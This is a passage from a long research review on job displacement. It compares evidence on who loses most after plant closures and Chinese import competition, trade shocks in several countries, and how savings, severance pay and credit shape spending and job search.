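In Sweden, by contrast, age, schooling, routine work and local conditions separated the workers far more clearly than how well their workplace paid, which Athey and colleagues also included in their forest. Gulyas and Pytka suggest that this may be because workers in the two countries lose earnings in different ways. Long-term losses come mostly from lower wages in Austria and mostly from joblessness in Sweden. Even within Austria, the workplace's pay premium matters most for wage losses, while age matters most for joblessness.

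Differences in study design probably add to the contrast. The Austrian sample stops at age 50, while the Swedish one runs to 60 and so includes the people with the most trouble finding work. The Austrian study also leaves out any year in which a person had neither a covered job nor registered unemployment, whereas the Swedish study counts years without earnings as zeros. Both Austrian choices exclude some joblessness, which probably makes premiums look more important.

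Even in a country where premiums matter, they cannot explain why colleagues' losses differ so much, because colleagues lose jobs at the same employer, in the same industry and town, at the same time. When Swedish workplaces with at least ten displaced workers closed, the tenth of each workplace's workers with the largest predicted losses lost 40 percent of their earnings on average in the first year, and the tenth with the smallest predicted losses lost 12 percent.

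### Group averages and individual outcomes

The differences are even larger among workers with very similar traits. Hanushek and colleagues describe a German heating and ventilation firm that closed in 2000. Of the 30 displaced workers they followed, 26 were men and 29 had completed an apprenticeship. In the third year the average loss reached about €18,000, or 38 percent of former earnings. Yet only about a third had suffered immediate, sharp losses. Others recovered quickly after a bad start, and some earned at least as much as the workers they were compared with.

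Losses were just as uneven across the whole German sample of 15,500 workers. The average loss over five years was 1.26 years of earnings, more than four times the most common loss of about three months' pay. Age, sex, education, citizenship, occupation, region and the identity of the closing firm together explained only about 17 percent of the variation in losses. The firm was the strongest predictor, and education by itself explained almost nothing.

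Education explains little of the variation in losses, even though the least educated lost more than twice as much as graduates. An example with age shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 older and 100 younger workers lose their jobs. In the next year, 40 of the older workers and 10 of the younger workers earn nothing, and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is 10 percent in the younger group and 40 percent in the older group, although nobody in the older group lost 40 percent. A forest would be right to rank the older group as more at risk, but age explains only 12 percent of the variation among the 200 people, because most of it is between those who found work and those who did not within each age group.

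When Hanushek and colleagues ran a causal forest on their German workers, the results were close to the Swedish ones. The tenth with the largest predicted losses earned 47 percent less in the year after the closure than in the year before, and the tenth with the smallest predicted losses earned 11 percent less. When the researchers instead ranked workers by each person's own estimated loss, the extremes were a fall of 83 percent and a gain of 18 percent. Much of that wider range is real, but ranking people by what happened to them always produces a wider range than ranking them by what could have been predicted beforehand.

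The 17 percent figure is only a rough guide to how predictable losses are. The German records hold fewer traits than the Swedish ones, and the regression adds up each trait's effect separately, so it misses the effects of combinations such as being old in a poor region. Better data and a more flexible model might explain more. But the regression also includes a separate term for every closing firm, which raises the figure by fitting some chance variation.

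Individual estimates also include changes in earnings that had nothing to do with the closure. A promotion, an illness or a new baby would have changed some people's earnings anyway, but the estimate counts that change as an effect of losing the job. To check that the results were more than noise, Hanushek and colleagues ran the same regression on the earnings of the comparison blends. The traits explained about 70 percent of the variation there, so the blends were not random, but this does not remove the unrelated changes from the displaced workers' own pay.

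The researchers also estimated "losses" in the same way for some workers who had kept their jobs, as if they had been displaced. Large losses were much rarer in this group than among displaced workers, but large gains were about as common. Nearly a quarter of displaced workers out-earned their comparison, but some of them would probably have done so anyway, so this is weak evidence that losing a job raises pay.

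### Choosing whom to help

Even when predictions for individual workers are poor, an employment office with places for a tenth of displaced workers can use them to do much better than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues tested several rules for choosing workers on the workplaces they had set aside, and measured the average first-year loss among the workers each rule would have selected.

| Rule | Average loss, first 5% selected | Average loss, first 25% selected |
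|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22% | 22% |
| Manufacturing workers, at random | 33% | 33% |
| Oldest workers | 43% | 33% |
| Oldest manufacturing workers | 46% | 36% |
| Full forest, using all traits | 50% | 40% |

They then searched all the traits for the best rule that used only two, which combined age with routine work, meaning jobs made up largely of repetitive tasks. With places for about a tenth of workers, the rule would select everyone aged about 59 or older, and those aged 51 to 58 whose jobs were among the most routine fifth. It did better than age or routine work alone, but not as well as the full forest. The two traits seem to work because they capture several others. Routine jobs, for example, are common in manufacturing and among people with little schooling.

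The rule identifies workers with large earnings losses, who are not always the ones a programme would help most. A retraining course might do more for a 45-year-old with a moderate loss than for a 60-year-old with a large one. The largest earnings losses also do not always lead to the largest falls in income. In Sweden, taxes and benefits offset 71 percent of the first-year loss for the worst-hit tenth of workers, but only about 50 percent for the less affected half. Predicted earnings losses and predicted losses of income after taxes and benefits were only moderately correlated, at 0.37.

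In the example of the 200 workers, helping only the older group would reach 40 of the 50 people who lost everything, but 60 of the 100 people helped would not have needed it. An office could give less unneeded help by waiting some months to see who is still out of work, but the wait would hurt workers if time out of work itself lowers their next wage.

### Switching early and moving away

Traits recorded before the layoff explain little of the difference in workers' losses, so Hanushek and colleagues also looked at what workers did afterwards. They call the quarter of workers with the smallest losses "adjusters" and the quarter with the largest "casualties". In the first year after the closure, more than 60 percent of adjusters had a job in a new industry, compared with 30 percent of casualties. About 40 percent of adjusters and 30 percent of casualties had changed occupation.

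Adjusters differed from casualties mainly in finding work soon and keeping it, so the comparison does not show that displaced workers should switch quickly. Only about 40 percent of casualties had found a new employer by the time switching was measured, and the rest had no new job to switch to. Among those who had found one, three quarters had changed industry, so casualties who were back at work were at least as likely as adjusters to have switched. Over five years, casualties changed occupation 1.34 times on average, compared with 0.84 times for adjusters.

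Hanushek and colleagues then paired 855 casualties with 855 adjusters of the same sex and age group who had worked in the same occupation at the same firm. The adjusters still moved into new jobs sooner, so those traits do not explain the difference. The pairing cannot show whether quick switching led to the recovery or whether employers hired the stronger candidates first. The wages suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Adjusters went to firms that paid about as well as their old ones and earned more there than the typical employee. Casualties went to lower-paying firms, and their own wages fell by about 60 percent, compared with a 20 percent fall in the firms' premiums.

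The German and Swedish findings on moving region seem to conflict. German adjusters changed labour market region 0.49 times on average over five years and casualties 0.38 times, and adjusters moved sooner. In Sweden, closures had little effect on moving. Three years after a closure, displaced workers from the worst places were only 1.8 percentage points more likely than their comparison group to have moved to another local labour market. For those from the best places, the difference was 0.7 points.

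The two studies disagree partly because they count different moves. The German figures include every change of region, even those that people would have made anyway, and count a move away and back as two. The Swedish figures include only the extra moves that followed a closure. Swedes may also be less willing to move after losing a job, but we cannot tell from these two studies. Among the German pairs, casualties made slightly more moves in total than adjusters (0.47 against 0.44). The German evidence shows at most that workers who recovered moved earlier, which leaves open whether moving helped them.

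### What the models do not observe

None of the three studies has data on savings, debts or personal contacts. The Swedish records come closest, because they show whether workers have a partner, their share of household earnings, whether they still live in the county where they were born and how often they have moved. A partner's income can cover the rent as savings can, and people who have never left a county may know more local employers. But these measures are indirect, since a worker who has never moved may have many contacts or may be unwilling to leave.

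The Austrian data don't even include schooling. Workers with high usual pay lost slightly fewer days of employment than those with low usual pay but considerably more in wages, about 15 percent for the top tenth against 7.5 percent for the bottom tenth. Gulyas and Pytka reasoned that high earners would spend longer out of work and lose less in wages, because they had probably saved more and could claim larger unemployment benefits, so they could afford to wait for a good offer. The result doesn't rule out an effect of savings, because usual pay also reflects skill, and skilled workers may have more to lose when they change jobs.

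Health, motivation, the quality of a person's work and the impression a candidate makes in an interview are also missing. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), a short article on the German results, attributes a substantial part of the differences between workers to luck and to factors that nobody can observe in advance. Savings and contacts could matter a great deal, but the large unexplained share is not evidence that they do, because it also includes the effects of ability, health, chance and ordinary changes in pay.

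## Import competition and the workers and places it hit

Studies of closures follow people who lost a job with one employer at one moment, but a rise in imports can hurt a whole industry, and every town that depends on it, for years. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2007 (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014, *Trade Adjustment*), while employment in American manufacturing fell from 18.3 million in 1991 to 13.9 million in 2007. Economists call this the China shock and have tracked both the workers and the places it hit. The places eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but newcomers took most of the new jobs.

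### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

An industry's exposure is the growth in imports from China relative to the size of the industry's American market:

exposure(j) = (rise in yearly US imports from China in industry j, 1991 to 2007) / (US shipments + imports − exports in industry j, 1991)

If Americans bought $10 billion of furniture in 1991 and yearly imports of Chinese furniture then grew by $1.5 billion, the industry's exposure would be 15 percentage points. Actual exposure averaged 32.6 points in the group of industries that includes toys and sports equipment, 16.7 in textiles, clothing and leather, and 0.6 in food and tobacco.

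A commuting zone's exposure adds up the exposure of its industries, each weighted by its share of local jobs at the start, s(i,j):

exposure(i) = Σ s(i,j) · exposure(j)

If furniture and food each provide 10 percent of a zone's jobs, and no other local industry competes with China, the zone's exposure is 0.10 × 15 + 0.10 × 0.6, or about 1.6 points. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in food has the same share of jobs in manufacturing but an exposure of only about 0.1 points. The researchers control for the manufacturing share, so their estimates depend on what the local factories made.

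Imports can also rise for domestic reasons. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories, so imports and American jobs grow together and import competition looks less harmful than it is. To isolate the growth that came from China's own expansion, Autor and colleagues use Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. They predict each American industry's import growth from the growth in those countries' imports of the same goods from China, then relate workers' earnings only to the predicted growth. In the simplest version of their analysis, this correction roughly doubled the estimated loss of earnings.

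The method fails if something other than China hit the same industries in all the rich countries at once, such as a new machine that replaced furniture workers everywhere. The researchers therefore controlled for each industry's investment in computers and other high-tech equipment. They also found almost no relationship between an industry's import growth after 1991 and earnings in that industry between 1976 and 1991, so the losses are unlikely to reflect a decline that began before China's exports took off.

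### Workers in exposed industries

The 2014 study used Social Security records to follow about 508,000 people from 1992 to 2007. All had earned at least a full-time minimum-wage salary in each of the four years before 1992. It assigned each person the import exposure of the industry they worked in at the start, even if they later changed industries. Otherwise, people who moved to less exposed industries would have dropped out of the exposed group, making its losses look larger.

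Over the sixteen years, manufacturing workers at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less in total than those at the 25th percentile, a gap equal to 46 percent of one year's former pay. That is far below the losses in studies of mass layoffs, but the two are not directly comparable, because this figure averages over everyone in the exposed industries, including the many who never lost a job, and the comparison workers also faced some Chinese competition.

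The more exposed workers lost income mostly because they earned less in the years when they worked, by about 2.6 percent a year. Very little of the loss came from whole years without work. Federal disability insurance replaced about 5 percent of the lost income. The records do not show who received other help, such as federal aid for workers displaced by trade.

The average hides a wide gap between low and high earners. The table divides workers into thirds by their pay before the shock, relative to others their age. It shows the difference in total earnings over sixteen years between workers at the same two percentiles of exposure, measured in years of former pay. Each figure is the study's estimate multiplied by the gap in exposure, so the rows may not add up exactly.

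| Pay before the shock | From the original employer | From other manufacturers | From employers outside manufacturing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.59 | +0.06 | −0.69 | −1.22 |
| Middle third | −0.57 | +0.18 | −0.28 | −0.66 |
| Top third | −0.61 | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.01 |

All three groups lost about the same amount at their original employer. High earners then made up nearly all of it elsewhere, mostly outside manufacturing, although the estimate of that gain is imprecise. Low earners from exposed industries did not make up the loss. They spent about as many years in jobs outside manufacturing as other low earners, but earned less in each of those years.

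Low earners who changed employers tended to stay in manufacturing, where Chinese competition kept growing. Autor and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have paid these workers more than they could get elsewhere, so that even a reduced factory wage was worth keeping. Across all workers in the study, those who changed jobs often moved from one exposed industry to another. By 2007, the exposure of workers' current industries still had a correlation of 0.43 with the exposure of their original industries. The correlation would have been 0.17 if everyone who left their original employer had gone to an industry without Chinese competition.

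High earners also left earlier. Exposure to import competition made low earners more likely to leave during a mass layoff, but its only clear effect on high earners was to make them more likely to leave shortly before one. Counting only people who left during the layoff would miss many of the workers who coped best.

Former pay is a strong predictor here, but the records contain no information on schooling or ability, and pay stands in for both. Low earners might therefore not have done as well as high earners even if they had been encouraged to leave manufacturing sooner.

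Workers with less than five years at their firm lost about a year of former pay to greater exposure to import competition, while those with longer service lost only about a tenth of a year. This seems to contradict the many layoff studies that find larger losses among long-serving workers. But those studies look only at people who have lost their jobs, and seniority rules may protect long-serving workers from losing theirs. Consistent with this, short-service workers lost more than twice as many years of employment at their original firm as longer-serving workers did.

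### Places that regained their jobs

*The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reviewed the evidence and found that wages and labour-force participation in areas exposed to import competition had stayed low for at least a decade, and that the job gains economists expected in other industries had not appeared. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used employer records from 43 states to extend the evidence to 2019, and found that the number of jobs in those areas had since begun to rise again.

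Exposure here is the growth in imports between 2000 and 2007, and the results are for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. By 2010, such a zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its 2000 working-age population, relative to other zones. By 2019, the loss had reached 1.4 percent, or about one manufacturing job in seven. Jobs outside manufacturing grew by only 0.5 percent of the original population up to 2010, but by 3.5 percent up to 2019. Total employment in 2019 was therefore higher than it would have been with average exposure, by 2.1 percent of the original population, and all of that gain came after 2010.

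Yet the share of working-age people with jobs was about one percentage point lower in 2019, although by then the estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Jobs had increased, but the population had grown faster. For example, a zone might have 100,000 working-age people, 70,000 of them with jobs. If it gains 2,100 jobs and 5,000 working-age people, employment rises to 72,100 but the employment rate falls from 70 to 68.7 percent.

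Because the records follow individuals, the researchers could trace the extra workers. The next table breaks down the 2.1 percent gain. It omits moves between a factory and a shop in the same zone because they do not change the total.

| Source of the change in employment, 2000 to 2019 | Percent of working-age population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who had started work | +1.68 |
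| Adults without a recorded job in 2000 who had found one | +1.04 |
| Fewer local workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −0.58 |
| More local workers leaving employment | −0.42 |
| Workers passing the age of 64 (remainder) | +0.10 |
| Total | +2.11 |

The adults without an earlier recorded job were largely immigrants taking their first American job. The young people included many US-born Hispanics. Women and college graduates made up a large share of the new workers. US-born white and Black workers without a college degree accounted for almost all the net job losses. Black workers held about 9 percent of manufacturing jobs in 2000, yet those without a degree accounted for nearly as much of the net loss as their far more numerous white counterparts.

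Only 6 percent of local employment growth outside manufacturing came from factory workers changing industries. More than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people who never went into manufacturing. A factory exposed to import competition may have laid off few people and instead stopped replacing those who retired.

The new jobs also paid less than the old ones. Over 80 percent of the lost manufacturing jobs had been in the top two thirds of the national earnings distribution, while 62 percent of the net gain in employment was in the bottom third. More than half of the growth was in health and education, with much of the rest in shops, restaurants and hotels. The researchers suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that retired factory workers may have helped create some of these jobs, because Social Security and Medicare bring money into a town whose exports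 have shrunk.

Part of the rebound may have been unrelated to trade, because the estimated growth in working-age population falls from 5 to 3 percent once the researchers account for zones' earlier population patterns. Some exposed places did much better than others, depending partly on which industries and institutions they already had.

All these estimates compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so they don't directly measure the national total. If imports eliminated 1 percent of jobs in every zone and another 2 percent in exposed zones, the comparison would show only the 2 percent. It would also miss a benefit that reached everyone, such as cheaper goods. Some of the young people who found work in exposed zones might otherwise have found it elsewhere, in which case the country gained less than those zones did.

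Economists need a model of how workers and firms respond across the whole economy to turn the local comparisons into a national figure, and they disagree about which model is right. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay by the China shock researchers for the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, attributes 1.5 to 2 million lost manufacturing jobs to the shock between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the sector's decline. Other economists estimate that globalisation as a whole increased manufacturing employment in those years, which Autor and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with the sector's overall decline.

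### The manufacturing workers of 2000

For workers already in manufacturing when the shock began, the results were worse. The researchers compared those in more exposed zones with those in less exposed ones, leaving out people as they passed 64. In 2019, each additional standard deviation of exposure went with these differences:

- 1.19 percentage points fewer were working in manufacturing in the same zone.
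- 1.63 points fewer were working in another zone.
- 2.49 points more were working outside manufacturing in the same zone.

Out of every 1,000 such workers, about 12 fewer had a local factory job, 16 fewer had a job elsewhere and 25 more had other local work. In total, only about 3 fewer had a job, compared with nearly 10 fewer in 2010. Their employment had almost recovered, but they still earned less in 2019 than similar workers in less exposed places, and many had moved from well-paying industries to ones that pay similar workers less.

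The differences may look small because this part of the study measures exposure by zone. A worker at a food plant in a furniture town counts as exposed, even though the plant has no Chinese competitors. The 2014 study measured exposure by the worker's own industry, so it came closer to identifying the workers who faced import competition directly.

Fewer workers left for jobs elsewhere, which surprised economists because many of their models assume that people leave places where jobs are disappearing. The drop in departures was largest in the first years of the shock and about half as large by 2019. White workers and workers without a degree accounted for it, while college graduates became more likely to move. Autor and colleagues list three possible reasons for the drop. Workers may have lacked the money to move or been unwilling to leave family and friends. Housing gets cheaper in a declining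 town, and benefit payments go further there. The other places where a furniture worker would look for a job may also have been losing furniture jobs.

The data are not enough to tell which of these reasons is right, but the third would help explain why arrivals in exposed zones fell even more than departures. A worker who might once have moved from one factory town to another had less reason to do so when both were shrinking. If that is why people stayed, a moving grant would have helped only those who could find work in a different kind of place.

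Workers without a degree, with low earnings in 2000 or in low-paying manufacturing industries adjusted worst. Factory workers from the bottom third of the earnings distribution became less likely to have a job, mainly because fewer of them rose into well-paid work. Those from the middle third also rose less often, even if they stayed in manufacturing in the same zone, and were more likely to fall into the bottom third. Workers from the top third lost jobs in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019.

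In Austria, workers from the firms with the highest wage premiums lost the most. In the exposed American zones, employment fell about twice as far among workers from low-premium manufacturing industries as among those from high-premium ones. The low-premium industries were more exposed to Chinese competition, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The Austrian and American findings are compatible because the Austrian result is mainly about wages. Americans from high-premium industries had regained employment by 2019, but more of them were working in low-premium industries, so many had probably lost a premium too.

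### Brazil, Finland and Canada

Outcomes after other trade shocks ranged from almost no lasting loss to a gap that kept widening for twenty years. *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, an earlier version of an article Dix-Carneiro and Kovak published in 2017, examines the tariff cuts that opened Brazil to imports in the early 1990s. In regions that had depended on protected industries, wages and employment in formal (registered) jobs fell further behind those in other regions year after year. People who had worked in those regions at the start also kept losing ground, and migration did not even out the differences. The researchers think this happened because owners stop investing in a region long before its factories and equipment wear out, so demand for labour keeps falling for many years. Records of formal jobs leave out people who turned to unregistered work, so total employment may have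 fallen less than formal employment.

In December 1990 the Soviet Union withdrew from its trade agreement with Finland, and Finnish exports to the Soviet Union fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP that winter, according to VoxEU's *Large trade shocks and economic crises*. *The Local Scarring Effect of Negative Trade Shocks* (Costinot, Sarvimäki and Vogel, 2024) compares workers in the same local labour market whose employers had depended to different degrees on Soviet customers. The more exposed workers earned less afterwards, and their losses were larger and lasted longer in markets where many other employers had also sold to the Soviet Union.

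In a 2022 version of the study, the researchers attributed this to wages not falling easily. When employers cannot cut pay, they cut jobs instead, so a town with many such employers has more people looking for work. This suggests that the local job market affects workers beyond their former employer's difficulties, though people in harder-hit markets may also have differed in other ways.

Canadian workers lost much less. Kovak and Morrow (2024), in *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, followed workers from 1984 to 2004. The agreement took effect in 1989. Workers in industries that lost more tariff protection were more likely to be laid off by large firms, but their total long-run earnings hardly changed. They earned less from their original employer and made up the difference in other manufacturing industries, construction and services. As in the United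 States, industries grew or shrank mostly because of where new workers took their first jobs.

The agreement also cut American tariffs, so Canadian manufacturers gained customers as well as competitors. Kovak and Morrow found that the American cuts helped workers, although the effects of both countries' cuts were small. The China shock brought the United States many more imports without a comparable rise in exports. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, lost fewer manufacturing jobs to the same competition. Unlike many low-paid Americans, displaced Canadians could also move to another manufacturer without facing a new wave of imports every few years.

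These explanations are partly conjecture, because the studies measure exposure in different units and the shocks differed in size, speed and duration. Kovak and Morrow (2023), in *Distributional Impacts of the Canada-US Free Trade Agreement*, found generally small effects on employment and total earnings for low-, middle- and high-income manufacturing workers. Low pay predicted large losses from Chinese competition in the United States, where low earners had few good alternatives, but not from the trade agreement in Canada, where other industries made up for most of the lost work.

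## Savings, severance pay and credit

Low earners lost the most when Chinese imports hit American factories, and they also tend to have little saved. The pay records behind most displacement studies do not show savings, so economists have used bank accounts, household surveys and the rules for severance pay and unemployment benefits to study whether money itself matters. There is strong evidence that money helps displaced workers keep up their spending and search for longer, but weak evidence that it helps them find better jobs.

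### Keeping up spending

*How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) linked customer records from Denmark's largest bank to payroll and tax data. It followed about 10,000 people who lost a steady job between 2010 and 2015, from 18 months before the loss to two years after. The records do not give the reason for leaving, but the results were similar, though less precise, for people who lost their jobs in a mass layoff.

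Over the two years, the average person lost wages worth about seven months of the household's former disposable income. Unemployment benefits and other public payments replaced two thirds of that, which left a gap of about 2.4 months' income. Households covered it as follows:

| Source | Share of the lost income |
|---|---|
| Saving less, or drawing on liquid savings | 49% |
| Cutting spending | 30% |
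| Gifts from family and friends, and other income | 10% |
| Higher pay for a partner | 7% |
| Borrowing more, or repaying debts more slowly | just under 5% |

Part of the 49 percent came from households no longer putting money aside each month, so they drew down their existing savings by less than the figure suggests. Total spending fell by 6 percent when the job ended and stayed 4 to 5 percent below its old level. People kept paying their utility bills and cut back hard on restaurants and bars.

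Households with little savings had to cut their spending much more. Andersen and colleagues found that spending cuts covered 41 percent of the lost income in households that had held less than two months' income in liquid savings about two years earlier, and 11 percent in households that had held at least that much. A partner's pay helped in much the same way. People living alone lost 3.6 months of household income, compared with 1.5 months for couples, and cut their spending by more.

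Unemployment benefits usually last six months in the United States, compared with up to two years in Denmark. Nearly half of American job losers report having no liquid savings when their job ends, according to Chetty (2008), *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*. Using American bank records, Ganong and Noel (2017) found in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* that spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6 percent at the start of unemployment, held steady while benefits lasted, and fell by a further 13 percent when they ran out. Surveys had usually measured a household's spending only once during unemployment, too seldom to show the second drop.

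The second drop is puzzling because workers can see it coming. A claimant who put aside $20 a week for 26 weeks would have $520 when the benefits stopped. In the version published in 2019, Ganong and Noel concluded that the pattern fits people who are short-sighted or strongly prefer to spend now, rather than people who plan carefully and merely lack cash. If so, a low bank balance may partly reflect how someone handles money, which could also affect their job search.

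### Searching for longer

Earlier American studies found that a 10 percent rise in unemployment benefits lengthens the average spell out of work by 4 to 8 percent. Economists usually blamed this on a weaker incentive to work, which they call moral hazard. Chetty argued that benefits also lengthen spells by giving cash to people who have little of it.

Suppose a worker could take a job at $600 a week and receives $300 a week in benefits. If the benefit rises to $350, the gain from taking the job shrinks from $300 to $250, which weakens the incentive. The worker also has $50 more for the rent, and so less need to accept the first offer. A cash grant that the worker keeps either way would ease the rent without changing the gain from taking the job. In Chetty's model the two parts add up like this:

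effect of $1 more in benefits on job search = effect of $1 more in cash − effect of $1 more in wages

Extra cash makes finding a job less urgent, so it reduces search effort or leaves it unchanged. A higher wage makes people search harder. A benefit that stops when the job starts reduces the gain from working just as a pay cut would, so the wage effect enters with a minus sign. The size of the cash effect depends on how much more an extra dollar matters to a worker when unemployed than when employed. It is close to zero for someone with enough savings to spend about the same either way, but can be large for someone living from one payment to the next.

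The reason unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment matters for policy. If they only weaken the incentive to work, the extra weeks are a waste that taxpayers pay for. But if they relieve a shortage of cash, they let people search as they would have if they had been able to save or borrow enough.

Chetty studied 4,560 spells of unemployment among American men between 1985 and 2000, comparing states and years with higher and lower unemployment benefits. In the quarter of men with the least liquid wealth, 68 percent were still unemployed after 15 weeks where benefits were high, compared with 55 percent where they were low. In the next quarter, the figures were 70 and 63 percent. In the wealthier half, the level of benefits made almost no difference. Benefits also had larger effects on men with mortgages and on single-earner families.

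These comparisons do not rule out that poorer men simply respond more to incentives. Chetty therefore used two surveys covering 2,441 men to study severance pay, which workers keep whether or not they find a job. After ten weeks, 75 percent of those who had received severance pay were still out of work, compared with 68 percent of the others. Among men whose age, pay, schooling and marital status suggested they had little saved, severance pay cut the initial rate of finding work by nearly half. It had little or no effect on the rest.

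Chetty combined the two results to work out how much of the effect of benefits comes from cash. Severance pay was worth about 21 weeks of benefits on average and lowered the initial rate of finding work by about 21 percent. Doubling the weekly benefit, which lasts up to 26 weeks, lowered that rate by about 41 percent. A grant worth 26 weeks of benefits would have lowered it by about 25 percent, or about 60 percent of the effect of doubling the benefit.

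This evidence is weakened by the fact that employers do not give severance pay at random. The men who received it were older and better paid and had longer service, and such workers may take longer to find a suitable job even without it. Chetty adjusted for these differences but acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive.

Natural experiments in Austria and Norway deal with this problem. Austrian employers had to pay a lump sum to departing workers with at least three years' service. In a 2007 study, David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared workers on either side of that threshold, where the payment was worth two months' pay. The payment lowered the rate of finding work by 8 to 12 percent over the first 20 weeks.

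In Norway, an agreement between the main employers' and trade union confederations gives long-serving workers who lose their jobs a lump sum only if they are over 50 on the day they leave. The payment was about 1.2 months of median take-home pay in the period studied by *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (Basten, Fagereng and Telle, 2012), which compared men aged 48 and 49 with men aged 50 and 51, allowing for the gradual effect of age. Men just over the age threshold stayed out of work 45 to 57 days longer, and the share back in work after a year was 6 to 7 percentage points lower, against an average of about 60 percent.

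A jointly financed fund makes the payments, so employers save nothing by dismissing people just before they turn fifty, and the researchers found no sign that employers did this. They also found no similar jump at other ages or at workplaces outside the agreement.

As in the United States, severance pay had the largest effect on those with little wealth. Basten and colleagues found that it had no statistically significant effect on how long men with above-median wealth searched for work. This counts against another explanation they considered, that people spend severance pay freely because they regard their savings as set aside for other things. People with savings could do that at least as easily as people without, so the payment should have lengthened their search too. The difference between richer and poorer men was clear when measured by total or financial wealth, but not by bank deposits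 alone.

The grant more than covered the pay a typical man lost by searching longer. Norwegian benefits replace about 62 percent of former pay for up to two years, so another 45 to 57 days out of work cost him roughly 0.6 to 0.7 months' pay. Whether the longer search was worthwhile depends on the job it led to.

### Finding a better job

For a long time, economists found little evidence that workers who could afford to turn down a bad offer ended up with a better one, as theory predicts. Nekoei and Weber (2015) noted in *Do unemployment benefits help people find better jobs?* that most earlier estimates of the effect of benefits on later wages were not significantly different from zero. The Austrian severance payment brought no economically meaningful gain in wages, and Basten and colleagues found that severance pay had no significant effect on wage growth between the old job and the new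 one.

Nekoei and Weber's 2017 article, *Does extending unemployment benefits improve job quality?*, compares Austrians on either side of an age limit above which benefits last longer. People who could draw benefits for nine more weeks were out of work only about two days longer, and their new jobs paid 0.5 percent more. That gain is about a twenty-fifth of the 12 percent gap in hourly pay that displaced workers in Washington State still faced after five years.

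In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in 2016 that longer unemployment benefits lowered later wages. This may be compatible with the Austrian result. Benefits let people hold out for better pay, but time out of work itself lowers the wage that employers offer, as Schmieder and colleagues' estimates also suggest. Nekoei and Weber argue that the balance between these effects can differ between groups of workers. Where longer benefits barely delay the return to work, as in Austria, the gain from holding out can outweigh the loss from time out of work.

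Severance pay slightly increased the loss of earnings, which is the measure most displacement studies use. Another 45 days without wages is about 12 percent of a year's earnings, and the Norwegian men did not get detectably better pay in return. Chetty would answer that earnings are the wrong test. People who search longer when they receive unconditional cash presumably value the extra time, whether they use it to look for a better match or for something else. That is a reasonable argument about welfare, but it means that cash can leave people better off without bringing their earnings closer to recovery.

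Wages may also be an incomplete measure of job quality. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews this research and finds more consistent evidence on job security than on wages. It cites Figueiredo and co-authors (2024), who found that displacement reduced the chance of having a permanent job by 19 percent within a year and 12 percent after five years. The reduction was significantly smaller for workers who had received a lump sum, and the money made twice as much difference to those who were short of cash. A permanent job could be very valuable to someone who has just been laid off, since one layoff often leads to another. Basten and colleagues could not check job security in Norway because most of the men's new jobs had only just begun when the data ended.

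### Borrowing

Credit could serve the same purpose as savings if people could get it after a layoff, but Danish households hardly used it. Although 63 percent of the people Andersen and colleagues followed owned their homes, these homeowners did not borrow more against their homes after losing a job. A few switched to mortgages with lower monthly payments. Other borrowing rose in the first month, and the share of people behind on their debts grew by about half a percentage point, from around 5 percent.

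Displaced workers who did not borrow may not have wanted to, but American evidence suggests that lenders are part of the reason. Unemployed homeowners in the United States often want to refinance but cannot because they have no job. Consistent with this, Chetty found that liquid wealth affected how workers responded to unemployment benefits, while home equity made no systematic difference.

Credit arranged before a layoff may be more useful than severance pay. Kyle Herkenhoff, Gordon Phillips and Ethan Cohen-Cole matched Americans' credit reports to their employment records and found that displaced workers with higher credit limits took longer to find a job and then earned more, at more productive firms. But lenders give higher limits to people with steadier incomes, so the result depends on how well the economists separated the effect of the limit from differences between borrowers.

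Basten and colleagues suggest lending to unemployed people, since loans must be repaid and so don't weaken the incentive to work as benefits do. Loans suit people whose income will recover, but many displaced workers earn less for years and would have to repay the loan out of a smaller wage. Similarly, savings worth two months' income can cover a gap between jobs but not years of lower pay. Wage insurance is meant for this longer-term loss, and tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job.

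### What a bank balance predicts

In simple comparisons, Chetty found no robust relationship between American men's savings and the time they spent unemployed, even though people with more savings should be out of work longer if cash lengthens the search. He explained that savers differ in other ways. They may be more patient, or unwilling to spend money set aside for a child's college fees, and some may have skills that get them hired sooner. Any of these differences could hide the longer searches seen when a rule gives money to some workers and not to others.

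Savings did not predict a faster recovery of earnings in Denmark either. Over two years, households with little saved regained about 51 percent of the lost wages through new jobs, compared with about 47 percent for those with more saved. Age probably accounts for some of the difference, because people under 47 had less saved than older people and earned more from new jobs.

After the 2008 recession, the real earnings of American workers with below-median wealth fell by 10 percent, while wealthier workers lost less, according to a 2024 study that Manning and Aguirre cite. Savings may not explain the difference, since people with little wealth also tend to have less secure jobs.

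Savings are a much better guide to who will face hardship than to whose pay will recover. Besides the Danish evidence on spending, Manning and Aguirre cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic showing that Americans with more liquid assets were less likely to fall into financial distress. In an earlier study of older workers, those with below-median wealth had lasting symptoms of depression after losing a job. An employment office that knew people's savings could therefore identify the households most likely to cut spending or fall behind on bills. Cash also changes job search most for people in these households.

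## Contacts, family ties and moving

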